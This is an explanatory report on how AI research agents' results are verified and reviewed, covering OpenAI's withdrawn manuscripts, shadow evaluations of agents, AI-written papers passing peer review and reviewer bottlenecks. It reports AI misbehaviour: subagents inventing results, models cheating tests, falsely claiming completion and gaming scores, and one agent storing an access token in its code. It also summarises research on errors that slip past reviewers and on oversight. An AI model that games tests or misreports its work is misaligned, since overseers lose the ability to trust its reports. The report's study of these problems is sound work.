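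In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a 79-page paper that claims a breakdown with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that nobody outside the team had yet said they had confirmed the formal statement, and that the team had not yet released a numerical certificate the proof depends on. Outsiders need that certificate to finish checking the proof.

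### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two relied on it. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some and correcting claims or a citation in others, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) and later coverage describe.

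OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and has warned that results without a formal proof may contain errors. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority of results, which nobody has yet checked in Lean.

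Individual mathematicians have covered only small parts of the collection. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. The only significant drawback for the company would have been a smaller announcement. Reviewers could have spent their first weeks on questions that software cannot answer, such as which results are new and worth using.

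Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, readers can't tell how often the model produces convincing but wrong proofs, and therefore how much to trust its unverified proofs. A list of attempts serves the same purpose in an experiment.

OpenAI has taken a different approach to a later result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. This avoids a public withdrawal, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the proof.

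### What developers release about experiments

Lean checks whether a statement follows from axioms, so it cannot confirm what an agent did, such as whether it used the test split. For most research agents, the closest substitute for a proof is the run record, and developers often publish only part of it.

Ding and colleagues drew their 24 working systems from 125 candidate works. Of the 24, 83% had public code but only 38% provided the seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run, a difference of about 11 systems. Only 38% reported any method for checking that a finding was new. An agent without one may rediscover a known result and present it as its own.

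The audit also covered nine systems that feed their results back into the next round of work. In seven, the loop ran again without a meaningful outside check. Another system's developers claimed to have such a check, but no outsider had confirmed it. Only the ninth, a materials-discovery system that predates language-model agents, had outside validation inside the loop.

These figures are rough, since with 24 systems each one changes a percentage by about four points. The sample centres on computing research, with five systems from neighbouring fields for contrast. A second person repeated the coding, and the two coders agreed less often about autonomy, novelty checks and the selection of results than about whether developers had released code or other files. The figures on released code, seeds and traces are therefore more reliable than those on novelty or on the nine loops. The figures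 also cover only what developers published, and a company may hold records it never released.

A sponsor inside the company can ask for the whole run record. She should do so before the run, since nobody can recover a seed that the system didn't save. The failures above suggest what else to demand:

- the software versions, and a command that rebuilds the main results table;
- the rule for choosing which attempts to report;
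- an account of how the agent checked that the finding was new;
- a list of the earlier results on which the finding depends;
- for a formal proof, the statement in a short separate file, with the name of the person who compared it with the paper.

The list of earlier results would have helped with the withdrawn manuscripts. If one result fails, the sponsor can use the list to find everything built on it without rereading the whole collection.

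### Is a correct result enough if nobody understands it?

Some scientists think that checks like these will still leave people with knowledge they cannot use. In *The Legibility Problem*, an Asimov Press essay, the computational biologist Carter argues that AI systems have no intrinsic reason to work within the concepts human scientists use, and that if people want real breakthroughs from them, "some loss of legibility may be inevitable". He worries mainly that discoveries will go unused because no human institution can sort through or apply the mass of AI output. He wants to address this without slowing research, by building archives for AI findings and systems that explain discoveries to people instead of making new ones.

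People need to understand what was found and where it applies, but they can sometimes wait for the explanation. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over some 70 years, although scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Carter points out that it came from a long chain of human experiments. Those experiments told doctors what the drug does and when it is safe, which was enough to prescribe it. His example therefore counts against his claim that discoveries people cannot interpret cannot be deployed.

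Mathematicians can use some correct results immediately. For example, many published theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true. A valid proof of the hypothesis removes that assumption from all of them, and mathematicians can then rely on those theorems without reading any of Alpöge's 17 million lines.

But almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, and mathematicians hoped that a proof would bring ideas they could use elsewhere. "We really wanted to know why it was true," said James Maynard of the University of Oxford. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended the release, writing that "the work on RH can begin".

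An earlier case supports Calegari. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of a theorem he still had small doubts about. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it. Alpöge likewise expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler proof. This work needs experts, which is why Campante, in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, expects demand for people who can explain AI results to rise.

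How much a missing explanation matters depends on what people want to do with the result. A theorem includes its own conditions, so anyone can rely on it when they hold, but an experiment has conditions that nobody wrote down. If the duplicate-pages study had passed every check, the company could remove duplicates for the same small model without knowing why this helps. To do the same for a model a hundred times larger, it would need a new test or a good explanation, and the explanation may cost much less.

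Carter's worry about stranded discoveries applies even to results that are correct and fairly clear. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts of OpenAI's October release, which fill about 40 pages. A Lean proof can establish that a theorem is true, but he still has to find the few theorems that matter to his work.

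## What final reviewers catch and what they miss

A rerun or a proof checker can settle one question about a result, but a final reviewer still has to combine the answers and decide whether anyone may rely on the result. The reviewer has the finished paper, the study contract and the run record, and usually far less time than the agent spent on the work.

### A final review in order

In the duplicate-pages study, the reviewer would start with the contract. She would list the paper's claims and mark the ones the contract permits. Suppose one claim in the abstract is that removing duplicates gives language models better medical knowledge. The contract permits only a claim about one small model and one set of questions, so the sentence has to change whatever the numbers are. She would also learn from the contract which files should exist, and without it she could miss some faults altogether.

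Next, she traces the main numbers back through the run record. She follows the 71.4% from the score file to the script that wrote it, then to the data the script read, which leads her to the validation split. If she can't trace every number, she should start with the ones the decision depends on.

She then reruns one key result. A paper's text is often not enough to do this. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a researcher who tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone and succeeded with 63.5% of them. Requesting the data and code may not help either. Another team did so for 204 randomly chosen *Science* papers and could reproduce only 26% of them. A reviewer inside a company should do better if the company saved the whole run record.

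After that, she compares the attempts in the logs with the attempts in the paper. The forty settings in this study show why omissions matter. Suppose none of the settings is really better than ordinary training, and the validation split has 1,000 questions. Chance typically moves a single score by about 1.5 points. The best of forty independent scores will on average be about 2.2 times that far above its true value, so the winning setting would appear to gain just over three points. The paper reports a gain of 2.5. (The real effect would be somewhat smaller, because models that answer the same questions tend to be lucky on the same ones.)

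It is worth asking whether the finding matters only at this point. The reviewer has to know whether other researchers have already found it, whether the comparison was fair, and whether a gain of this size would change what the company does. Run records don't help much with these questions, so she needs to know the field.

Finally, the reviewer accepts, returns or refuses the result. Returning it makes sense when specific work would repair it, such as scoring the ten models on the test split. She should refuse it when the design can't answer the question, however much work the agent adds. In both cases, her written reasons stay with the result.

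### Two research questions and two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on, so the agents could not look up the answers. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same problems, graded the agents' papers. The paper calls this a shadow evaluation.

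One question was whether researchers could measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate because the data have changed. Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for model use, separate computing credits and full web access. Each could also send drafts to AI reviewers. People intervened to grant the extension, fix a bug in the agent software, and ask for a more readable rewrite because the first versions were inscrutable.

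The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality traits | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
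| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

#### What the experts found in the papers

David Africa of the UK government's AI Security Institute reviewed the paper on personality traits. He objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five main traits. It had also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, which could exaggerate the effect. He found the prose so dense and full of qualifications that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done.

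Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the other paper. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". He recognised the agent's alternative method as a version of published work and noticed that the main text and an appendix described it differently. The method also scored only 0.60 on real changes in the data, compared with 0.76 on artificial ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

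Both experts also liked parts of the work. The literature reviews impressed them, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa thought one minor finding was significant: a model could pick up the style of harmful training examples without starting to behave harmfully.

#### What came out only in the logs

According to AI as Normal Technology, Kirgis's team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs and learned from them how the papers had become so weak. The agent working on personality traits had planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods. After five hours it had some positive results from the first method and dropped the other two. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000.

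The AI reviewers had already raised many of the experts' objections. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews mixed the fatal faults with many small ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept the flawed designs. A human reviewer who returns a paper to an agent can expect the same response unless she says which experiment has to change.

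The logs also contained information that no reader could have got from the papers. Subagents had invented or misrepresented results five times, and each time the agent in charge caught the problem before the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions more attractive, but they found that one agent had saved an access token, which works much like a password, in its code repository.

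In these two cases, the papers alone were enough to justify the verdicts. The logs would matter far more for a convincing paper, because they might contain the only reason to reject it.

#### The limits of two cases

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Africa and Nguyen are co-authors of the evaluation, and some members of its core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at runaway speed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have published the expert reviews so that others can judge them.

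The design may have encouraged weak papers, because the agents had to submit something and could not just report failure. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made most of the same mistakes on the question about changed data, although it managed its budget quite differently, spending the $3,000 in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

They also point out that, because both papers were poor, they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. The same problem applies to the human experts, though their objections were specific enough for others to check. A better test would include some good papers.

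### AI-written papers that passed peer review

Papers by other agents have done better with reviewers who did not know which papers AI had written. The best-known cases come from workshops at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are smaller than the main conference and have lower standards for acceptance.

| | The AI Scientist | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sakana AI, with university researchers | Autoscience Institute |
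| Venue | "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop | ICLR 2025 workshops |
| Papers submitted | 3 | 4 |
| Papers accepted | 1, judging by its scores | 3 |
| Human help | People set the topic and selected the best outputs | The amount varied between papers |

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three papers generated by the AI Scientist were submitted to a workshop. The workshop reviewed 43 papers and accepted 70% of them. Its reviewers knew that some papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave one of the three AI-generated papers a 6, a 7 and a 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the usual threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short of it.

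The researchers had agreed beforehand to withdraw all three papers, so the successful one never went through meta-review, the stage at which the organisers make the final decision. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected it, although Lu and colleagues report that the organisers would very likely have accepted it.

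Nobody edited the papers, but people chose the most promising outputs at each stage and then the three papers to submit. Lu and colleagues argue that this selection only saved money, because without it the system would still have produced the same papers among many others. That is a fair defence of the claim that the system can write such a paper. But a company that wanted to use the system without human selection would need it to pick out the good paper itself, and the experiment did not test whether it could.

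Carl's record is harder to assess because most of the details come from the company or a competitor. In *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically*, Buntz (2025) reports the three acceptances out of four and a later full-length workshop paper for which Autoscience says people corrected only citations and formatting. Sakana AI describes work by an unnamed group, apparently Autoscience, in the conference's "Tiny Papers" track. It says people wrote the related work section, polished the language and edited the citations. It also says the reviewers' average scores favoured rejection, but the track accepted the papers because it aims to be inclusive.

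A third system, Intology's Zochi, got a paper into a more demanding venue, the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading language technology conference. People checked Zochi's results before submission and dealt with the reviewers, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*.

In the same article, Jodi Schneider of the University of Wisconsin–Madison says a mediocre graduate student could also get one of three papers into a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. If each paper independently had a 70% chance, at least one of three would be accepted 97% of the time. The AI Scientist's single acceptance is therefore compatible with work well below the workshop's average. Sakana AI's own researchers reviewed all three papers and judged none of them good enough for the main conference.

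### Why acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is correct

Even a better acceptance record would not show that the papers were correct. NeurIPS, for example, asks reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but does not expect them to verify every line. Decisions also depend heavily on who reviews the paper. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

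Researchers have planted errors in manuscripts to measure how many of them reviewers find. In the controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and training helped little.

If reviewers miss most serious errors, acceptance only slightly raises the odds that a paper is sound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of 100 papers contain a serious error, and reviewers find 30% of these errors and reject the papers. They stop 12 flawed papers and miss 28. If they reject nothing else, 28 of the 88 accepted papers are flawed, or 32%, compared with 40% before review. Rejecting dull papers as well would lower that share only if dull papers were more likely to be flawed.

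Published papers contain many mistakes. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly selected AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, more than four per paper. The researchers considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive. The true number may be higher, because the checker found only 60% of another 90 mistakes that the team planted.

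AI-written papers add a selection problem. An agent can produce one cheaply, so a developer can submit many, announce the successes and never mention the rest. Readers can learn little from acceptances unless the developer also reports every submission. In the AI Scientist experiment the developers did report every submission, so their account is more informative than a press release about a single accepted paper.

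### The argument that review will get harder

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute expect reviewers of alignment research to have more trouble with agents' mistakes than with human ones (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026). In their scenario, agents help produce the evidence that a company's next AI model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. People approve a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even though none of the agents tried to deceive them.

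The argument starts from tasks that have no clear criterion of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an honesty test on today's model implies about a more capable one. Scientists in every field make such misjudgments, but later experiments usually expose them. If a company releases a dangerous model based on a wrong assessment, the model may cause harm before anyone corrects the error.

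Because of this last point, the argument is strongest where a result leads to a decision that nobody can safely test or reverse. It is weaker for the duplicate-pages result, since a company that wrongly accepts it may waste money on a large model but can measure that model and change course.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why review would miss more of the agents' errors, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

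#### Errors where reviewers are least likely to look

Developers train models partly on human approval. If people approve a wrong answer because they missed the mistake, training rewards that kind of mistake, while it discourages the kinds people notice. The remaining errors should therefore be concentrated in the parts of the work that people check badly.

The mechanism is plausible, and OpenAI's research on prover-verifier games offers some support for it. When researchers rewarded a model for convincing a checker of wrong answers, its mistakes became subtler, although the test with people was small. Rewarding the model for answers that were both correct and convincing made its solutions easier for people to judge, which suggests that this outcome is not inevitable.

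Bowkis and colleagues also cite bad behaviour in current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce false successes under pressure, but not that these successes are concentrated where reviewers fail to look. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

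#### Mistakes that people would not make

Reviewers learn from experience which mistakes human researchers tend to make, but agents may make different ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the name and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it.

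Research agents do sometimes behave in unfamiliar ways. Anthropic's researchers had not predicted any of the tricks that their automated alignment researchers used to raise their scores. In the shadow evaluations, an agent declared its paper finished with seven hours left, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. But the faults in the two agents' papers were ones that an expert could recognise from the text, such as hand-picked traits and a sweeping conclusion from a few experiments. Unfamiliar behaviour can therefore lead to familiar errors, but these examples do not show how often reviewers would miss unfamiliar ones.

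#### Arguments that people cannot evaluate

A solution for aligning very capable systems might depend on concepts that people do not have, or on patterns that a model has learned from more data than any person could study. Reviewers could then find no errors simply because they could not follow the argument.

This is a prediction about future research. Mathematics already has proofs that nobody has read in full, but a proof checker can do part of the reviewer's job there. No comparable program can check whether an honesty test on one model is good evidence about the next model's honesty.

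#### Errors that go together

Agents that run on the same model share its training data and its blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe, but that all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, ten papers leave the same 10% risk as one. A reviewer who assessed every paper correctly but treated them as independent might consider that risk negligible.

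Correlation among reviewers is the best-measured problem, though the measurements come from AI systems that judge work. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores.

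A standard formula connects these findings. If the errors in n scores have an average correlation of r, averaging the scores removes about as much error as averaging this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The result is 1.8 for nine scores and a correlation of 0.49. This comparison is rough because AI reviewers may agree partly for good reasons, such as real differences in quality between papers.

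Agents that write papers may share errors in the same way, but these studies did not measure that. Different AI systems also overlap less in some tasks. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93.

#### The proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues want developers to train agents to do these hard-to-judge tasks reliably, and they consider two main approaches. One is to train agents on similar tasks with answers that people can check, such as predicting the outcome of an experiment, and hope that the skill carries over. It is hard to confirm that it has, because nobody can grade the real task directly.

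The other approach is scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a result until a person has to decide only one small point. But experts may disagree even on that point. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine many small judgments when one hidden assumption could make all of them wrong.

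They suggest several experiments that researchers could run now. Non-experts could use these methods to judge work that is hard for them but easy for specialists, and their verdicts could be checked against the specialists'. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. An agent could also condense a large collection into a few new studies that people have time to read properly, although reviewers would then depend on what it kept.

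### How people check, and what helps them

Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Bowkis and colleagues predict that people under pressure to approve large amounts of AI work will miss more mistakes, citing a 2012 review of research on this bias. That review appeared in a medical informatics journal long before today's research agents, so it doesn't measure how often final reviewers of these agents' papers make errors.

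Reviewers who know that an AI system wrote a paper might also be stricter than usual. Africa and Nguyen showed no deference to the agents, but they were experts on the exact question. An employee with a deadline and less knowledge of the subject could react differently.

The trials with planted errors give a baseline, but the people in them mostly reviewed conventional manuscripts. If two reviewers each independently find 30% of the errors, together they find 51%, because 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. Four such reviewers would find 76%. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly. This makes it harder for a conference to reach a verdict, but it helps reviewers find more errors between them if they notice different ones. The gain from adding reviewers is likely to be smaller in practice, because some errors are hard for everyone to find.

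Omissions are probably among the errors that final reviewers miss. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that escaped every system were pieces of information he had deleted from a paper. Giving one reviewer the study contract and the list of attempts is more useful for catching omissions than adding reviewers.

People can also check a specific suspicion more easily than a whole paper. In *To Err Is Human*, the AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes, and people rejected 53 of them after deciding which were real. This lets people use their judgment where it is most likely to matter, but automation bias may lead them to stop looking at passages the software did not flag. Reviewers could reduce that risk by reading the paper and noting their own concerns before they see the list.

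Bowkis and colleagues also mention interfaces that require the agent to point out its most important decisions, which would have led Africa straight to the choice of five traits. Another aid they mention is the Delphi method, in which experts judge a question separately, see a summary of one another's answers and then revise their own, so that the first confident speaker has less influence. They expect such measures to help but not to be enough for the hardest tasks.

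A more unusual design limits the choices a person can make. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a system in which an AI model rates the possible actions at each step and offers the person only some of them. A setting, ε, controls how much choice the person has. At ε = 1 the person can choose any action, and near ε = 0 the system can leave only the action the AI rates highest.

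The method was designed for a series of decisions in which an AI can estimate how good each action is. A reviewer might use it to choose which of several hundred runs to inspect next, with some random runs added in case the AI's ratings are poor. It would be a bad way to choose the verdict, because the software could wrongly remove "refuse" from the list of options when the reviewer needed it.

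## How long final review takes and how it can be shortened

A final review might take two working days. That adds little to a two-week study but a lot to one that an agent finishes in an afternoon.

### How review limits the gain from faster agents

Suppose, for illustration, that a study takes 10 days to produce and 2 days to review, and agents then learn to produce it 20 times faster.

| | Production | Review | Total | Speed-up |
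|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 days | 2 days | 12 days | – |
| Production 20 times faster | 0.5 days | 2 days | 2.5 days | 4.8 times |
| Production 40 times faster | 0.25 days | 2 days | 2.25 days | 5.3 times |
| Production 20 times faster, review twice as fast | 0.5 days | 1 day | 1.5 days | 8 times |
| Production 20 times faster, no review | 0.5 days | none | 0.5 days | 24 times |

The company gets its result 4.8 times sooner, but would get it 24 times sooner if it skipped the review. The reviewer still takes two days, which now make up 80% of the total time instead of 17%.

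By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. Blekhman applies this to research in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. In the example above, even agents that finished the study instantly could not make the whole process more than six times faster.

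Once production takes half a day, the company saves more time by speeding up the review than by speeding up the agents. Halving the review time saves a full day, while doubling the agents' speed again saves only six hours.

The 24-fold figure also leaves out the time needed to repair errors that a review would have caught. If skipping review saves two days per result but lets through a serious error in one result out of ten, and each of these errors later takes 20 days to repair, then skipping review saves no time on average.

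### How a queue forms

So far we have assumed that a reviewer is always free when a result arrives. Suppose instead that agents produce 30 results a week and the company has five reviewers, who each work five days a week and need two days per result. They can review 12.5 results a week, so the queue grows by 17.5 a week and reaches 210 after 12 weeks.

A result that joins the queue at that point will wait about 17 weeks before anyone opens it, if the reviewers take results in order. By then the company may have replaced the model the study was about. Faster agents would only lengthen the queue, because the reviewers would still review 12.5 results a week.

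To keep up with 30 results, the company would need 12 reviewers, or five who could each finish a review in less than seven hours. It would also need some spare capacity, since results rarely arrive at an even pace.

### More output than people can check

Gusev and Bernal Neira had this problem with their own agents in 2026. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a field or topic, a collection of papers, some software and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within a few weeks the agents had produced material for 45 papers in optimization theory and the physical sciences, 22 of them complete drafts, and had proposed eight programmes of experiments in catalysis. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. At pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

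The two researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. If each of the 53 items takes three working days, one person would need 159 working days, or more than seven months. They think three days is a short time to check a full paper carefully. But nobody has done the full review, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction, and some items might be worth only an hour. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but this is weak evidence about the rest.

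Their earlier tools had a person check each result before the work moved on. They now think this mostly made the agents wait. Removing those checks let the agents produce much more, but also moved all the human checking to the end.

The problem looks milder in a broader survey, for which the research group MIT FutureTech worked with Google and Google DeepMind and questioned 637 scientists based in Britain or the United States. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. That is a substantial share, but the other 54% keep at least three quarters of the time they save. The survey covers scientists who use AI in their work, and few of them are likely to have agents that write papers on their own.

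### A company that doubled its code

Software companies have longer records of what happens when AI systems produce more than people can review. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before the change goes in.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. It covered 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer submitted 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Total pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

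| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. Almost all of the extra work was approving changes without a comment. AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than the same developer's other changes of similar size.

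The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that is becoming hard to maintain. They also attribute only part of the increase in output to AI. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at a company with unlimited AI tools and many new projects, where they would expect an unusually large gain.

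In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. In public code from 224 organisations with AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review generally declined as signs of automation increased.

#### What software can and cannot show about research

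Code review is a reasonable model for final review in that somebody has to approve the work before others build on it. When their load doubles, final reviewers may therefore respond as the reviewers in the company's records did, by approving more work and commenting on a smaller share of it. A research manager who counts only completed reviews would not notice this change.

The records cannot show how many wrong research results would pass review. Programs usually come with tests, a bad change often breaks something visible, and a developer can undo it quickly. If a research team wrongly concludes that removing duplicate pages helps, no error message appears, and the team may train an expensive model before anyone notices the mistake. The median code change at the company was also only 61 lines long by the end, while a final reviewer of research may have a long paper and hundreds of runs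 to examine. Research reviews could therefore take longer and miss more errors than code reviews.

Twice as many pull requests do not mean twice as much useful software, either. Counting papers has the same problem, and perhaps a worse one, because a weak paper takes as long to review as a good one. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an AI system that screened 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct and 13 were meaningful. If each check had taken two days, reviewers would have spent about 31 days for every meaningful solution.

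### Hiring more reviewers

Hiring more reviewers may not be enough to shorten final review, because reviewers need to know the field. If a company takes six months to train one, its agents may have doubled their output by then.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, works out how much time extra reviewers buy. The load on reviewers is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. If that load grows by a constant percentage each year, while hiring adds the same number of reviewers each year, the load always overtakes the reviewers eventually. Suppose the load grows by 30% a year and there is no further hiring. Doubling the number of reviewers then postpones the overload by

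ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

which is simply the time the load takes to double. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load would buy only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps much more, because the load then takes longer to double every time.

This mathematical argument assumes growth rates, and no real load grows at a constant percentage forever. It also applies to places where anyone can submit work, such as journals, courts and patent offices. A company decides how many agents it runs, so if they produce 12 more results a week than its reviewers can check, it can hire five more reviewers or give the agents less to do.

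### Limiting output

arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month in 2026. Such a rule is easy to enforce, and like the limits on sponsored papers it makes people choose their best work. It also treats a three-page note and a 166-page proof as the same amount of work.

Naito suggests limiting the total review load instead of the number of submissions. Software would score each submission on things it can count, such as pages, claims and references, and the institution would accept only as much as its reviewers can handle. Submissions over the limit would have to wait. The score would not include a judgment of the content, because an AI judge might be wrong and a human judge would use up the time the limit is meant to save. In simulations, the limit postponed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. But the simulations used assumed figures, and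 countable features do not always predict review time, since a one-page paper with a single surprising number could take longer to check than a long survey.

A company could use a simpler rule and let its agents have at most 25 results waiting for review, which is two weeks' work for the five reviewers. When the queue is full, the agents would start no new studies and work on those already in it. They might test a finding on new data, rerun an experiment with different seeds, or drop a result that a later one has made irrelevant. Some computing power might sit idle, but the reviewers would get fewer results and better evidence for each.

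Agents can also present their work in a form that is faster to review. Gusev and Bernal Neira want agent-produced work divided into separate claims, each with a list of the checks it has passed and what remains unchecked. A reviewer could then go straight to the unchecked parts, as long as the list comes from the checking software rather than the agent's own account.

### Reviewing by level of risk

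The five reviewers could also spend less time on results that can do little harm. Here is one way to divide the 30 results a week, again with invented numbers.

| Use of the result | Results a week | Check | Reviewer days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large training run or a safety decision | 6 | Full review, two days each | 12 |
| Other teams' studies | 12 | Half a day on the contract and main number | 6 |
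| Rough ideas that somebody will test again | 12 | Full review of two chosen at random | 4 |
| Total | 30 | | 22 |

The reviewers have 25 days a week between them, three more than they need to keep up. The most important results still get two days.

This only works if somebody sorts the results sensibly. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a paper that argues against routine human review of software, proposes that people step in when an agent reports that it is uncertain or when a change crosses a set risk threshold. The threshold is the safer trigger, because an agent that has misread its own data may still be certain of the result. In one benchmark of scientific workflows that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, three quarters of the failed runs in Claude Code ended with a message that the work was complete.

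A company should therefore sort results by what would happen if they were wrong and by whether it could undo the damage. It should also set the categories before it sees the results, since a manager in a hurry will be tempted to call an attractive finding low-risk.

A result's risk can change after the review. Suppose a rough idea about duplicate pages passes with no human check, and six weeks later another team wants to use it in the company's next large model. The idea then needs a full review, but the team will know this only if it is still labeled as unchecked by a human.

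If the ten rough ideas that no one checks each week go straight into other studies, that part of the process is fully autonomous, even if someone checks the other twenty results.

### Checking a random sample

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers have accepted, as factories do with products when they can't inspect every item. The experts would publish the error rate and repeat the check whenever the models change.

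A small sample gives less reassurance than one might expect. Suppose 5% of results contain a serious error and a reviewer who checks a flawed result has a 70% chance of finding the error. Each check then has a 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 chance of finding one. The chance that 20 checks find at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.035)²⁰ ≈ 0.51

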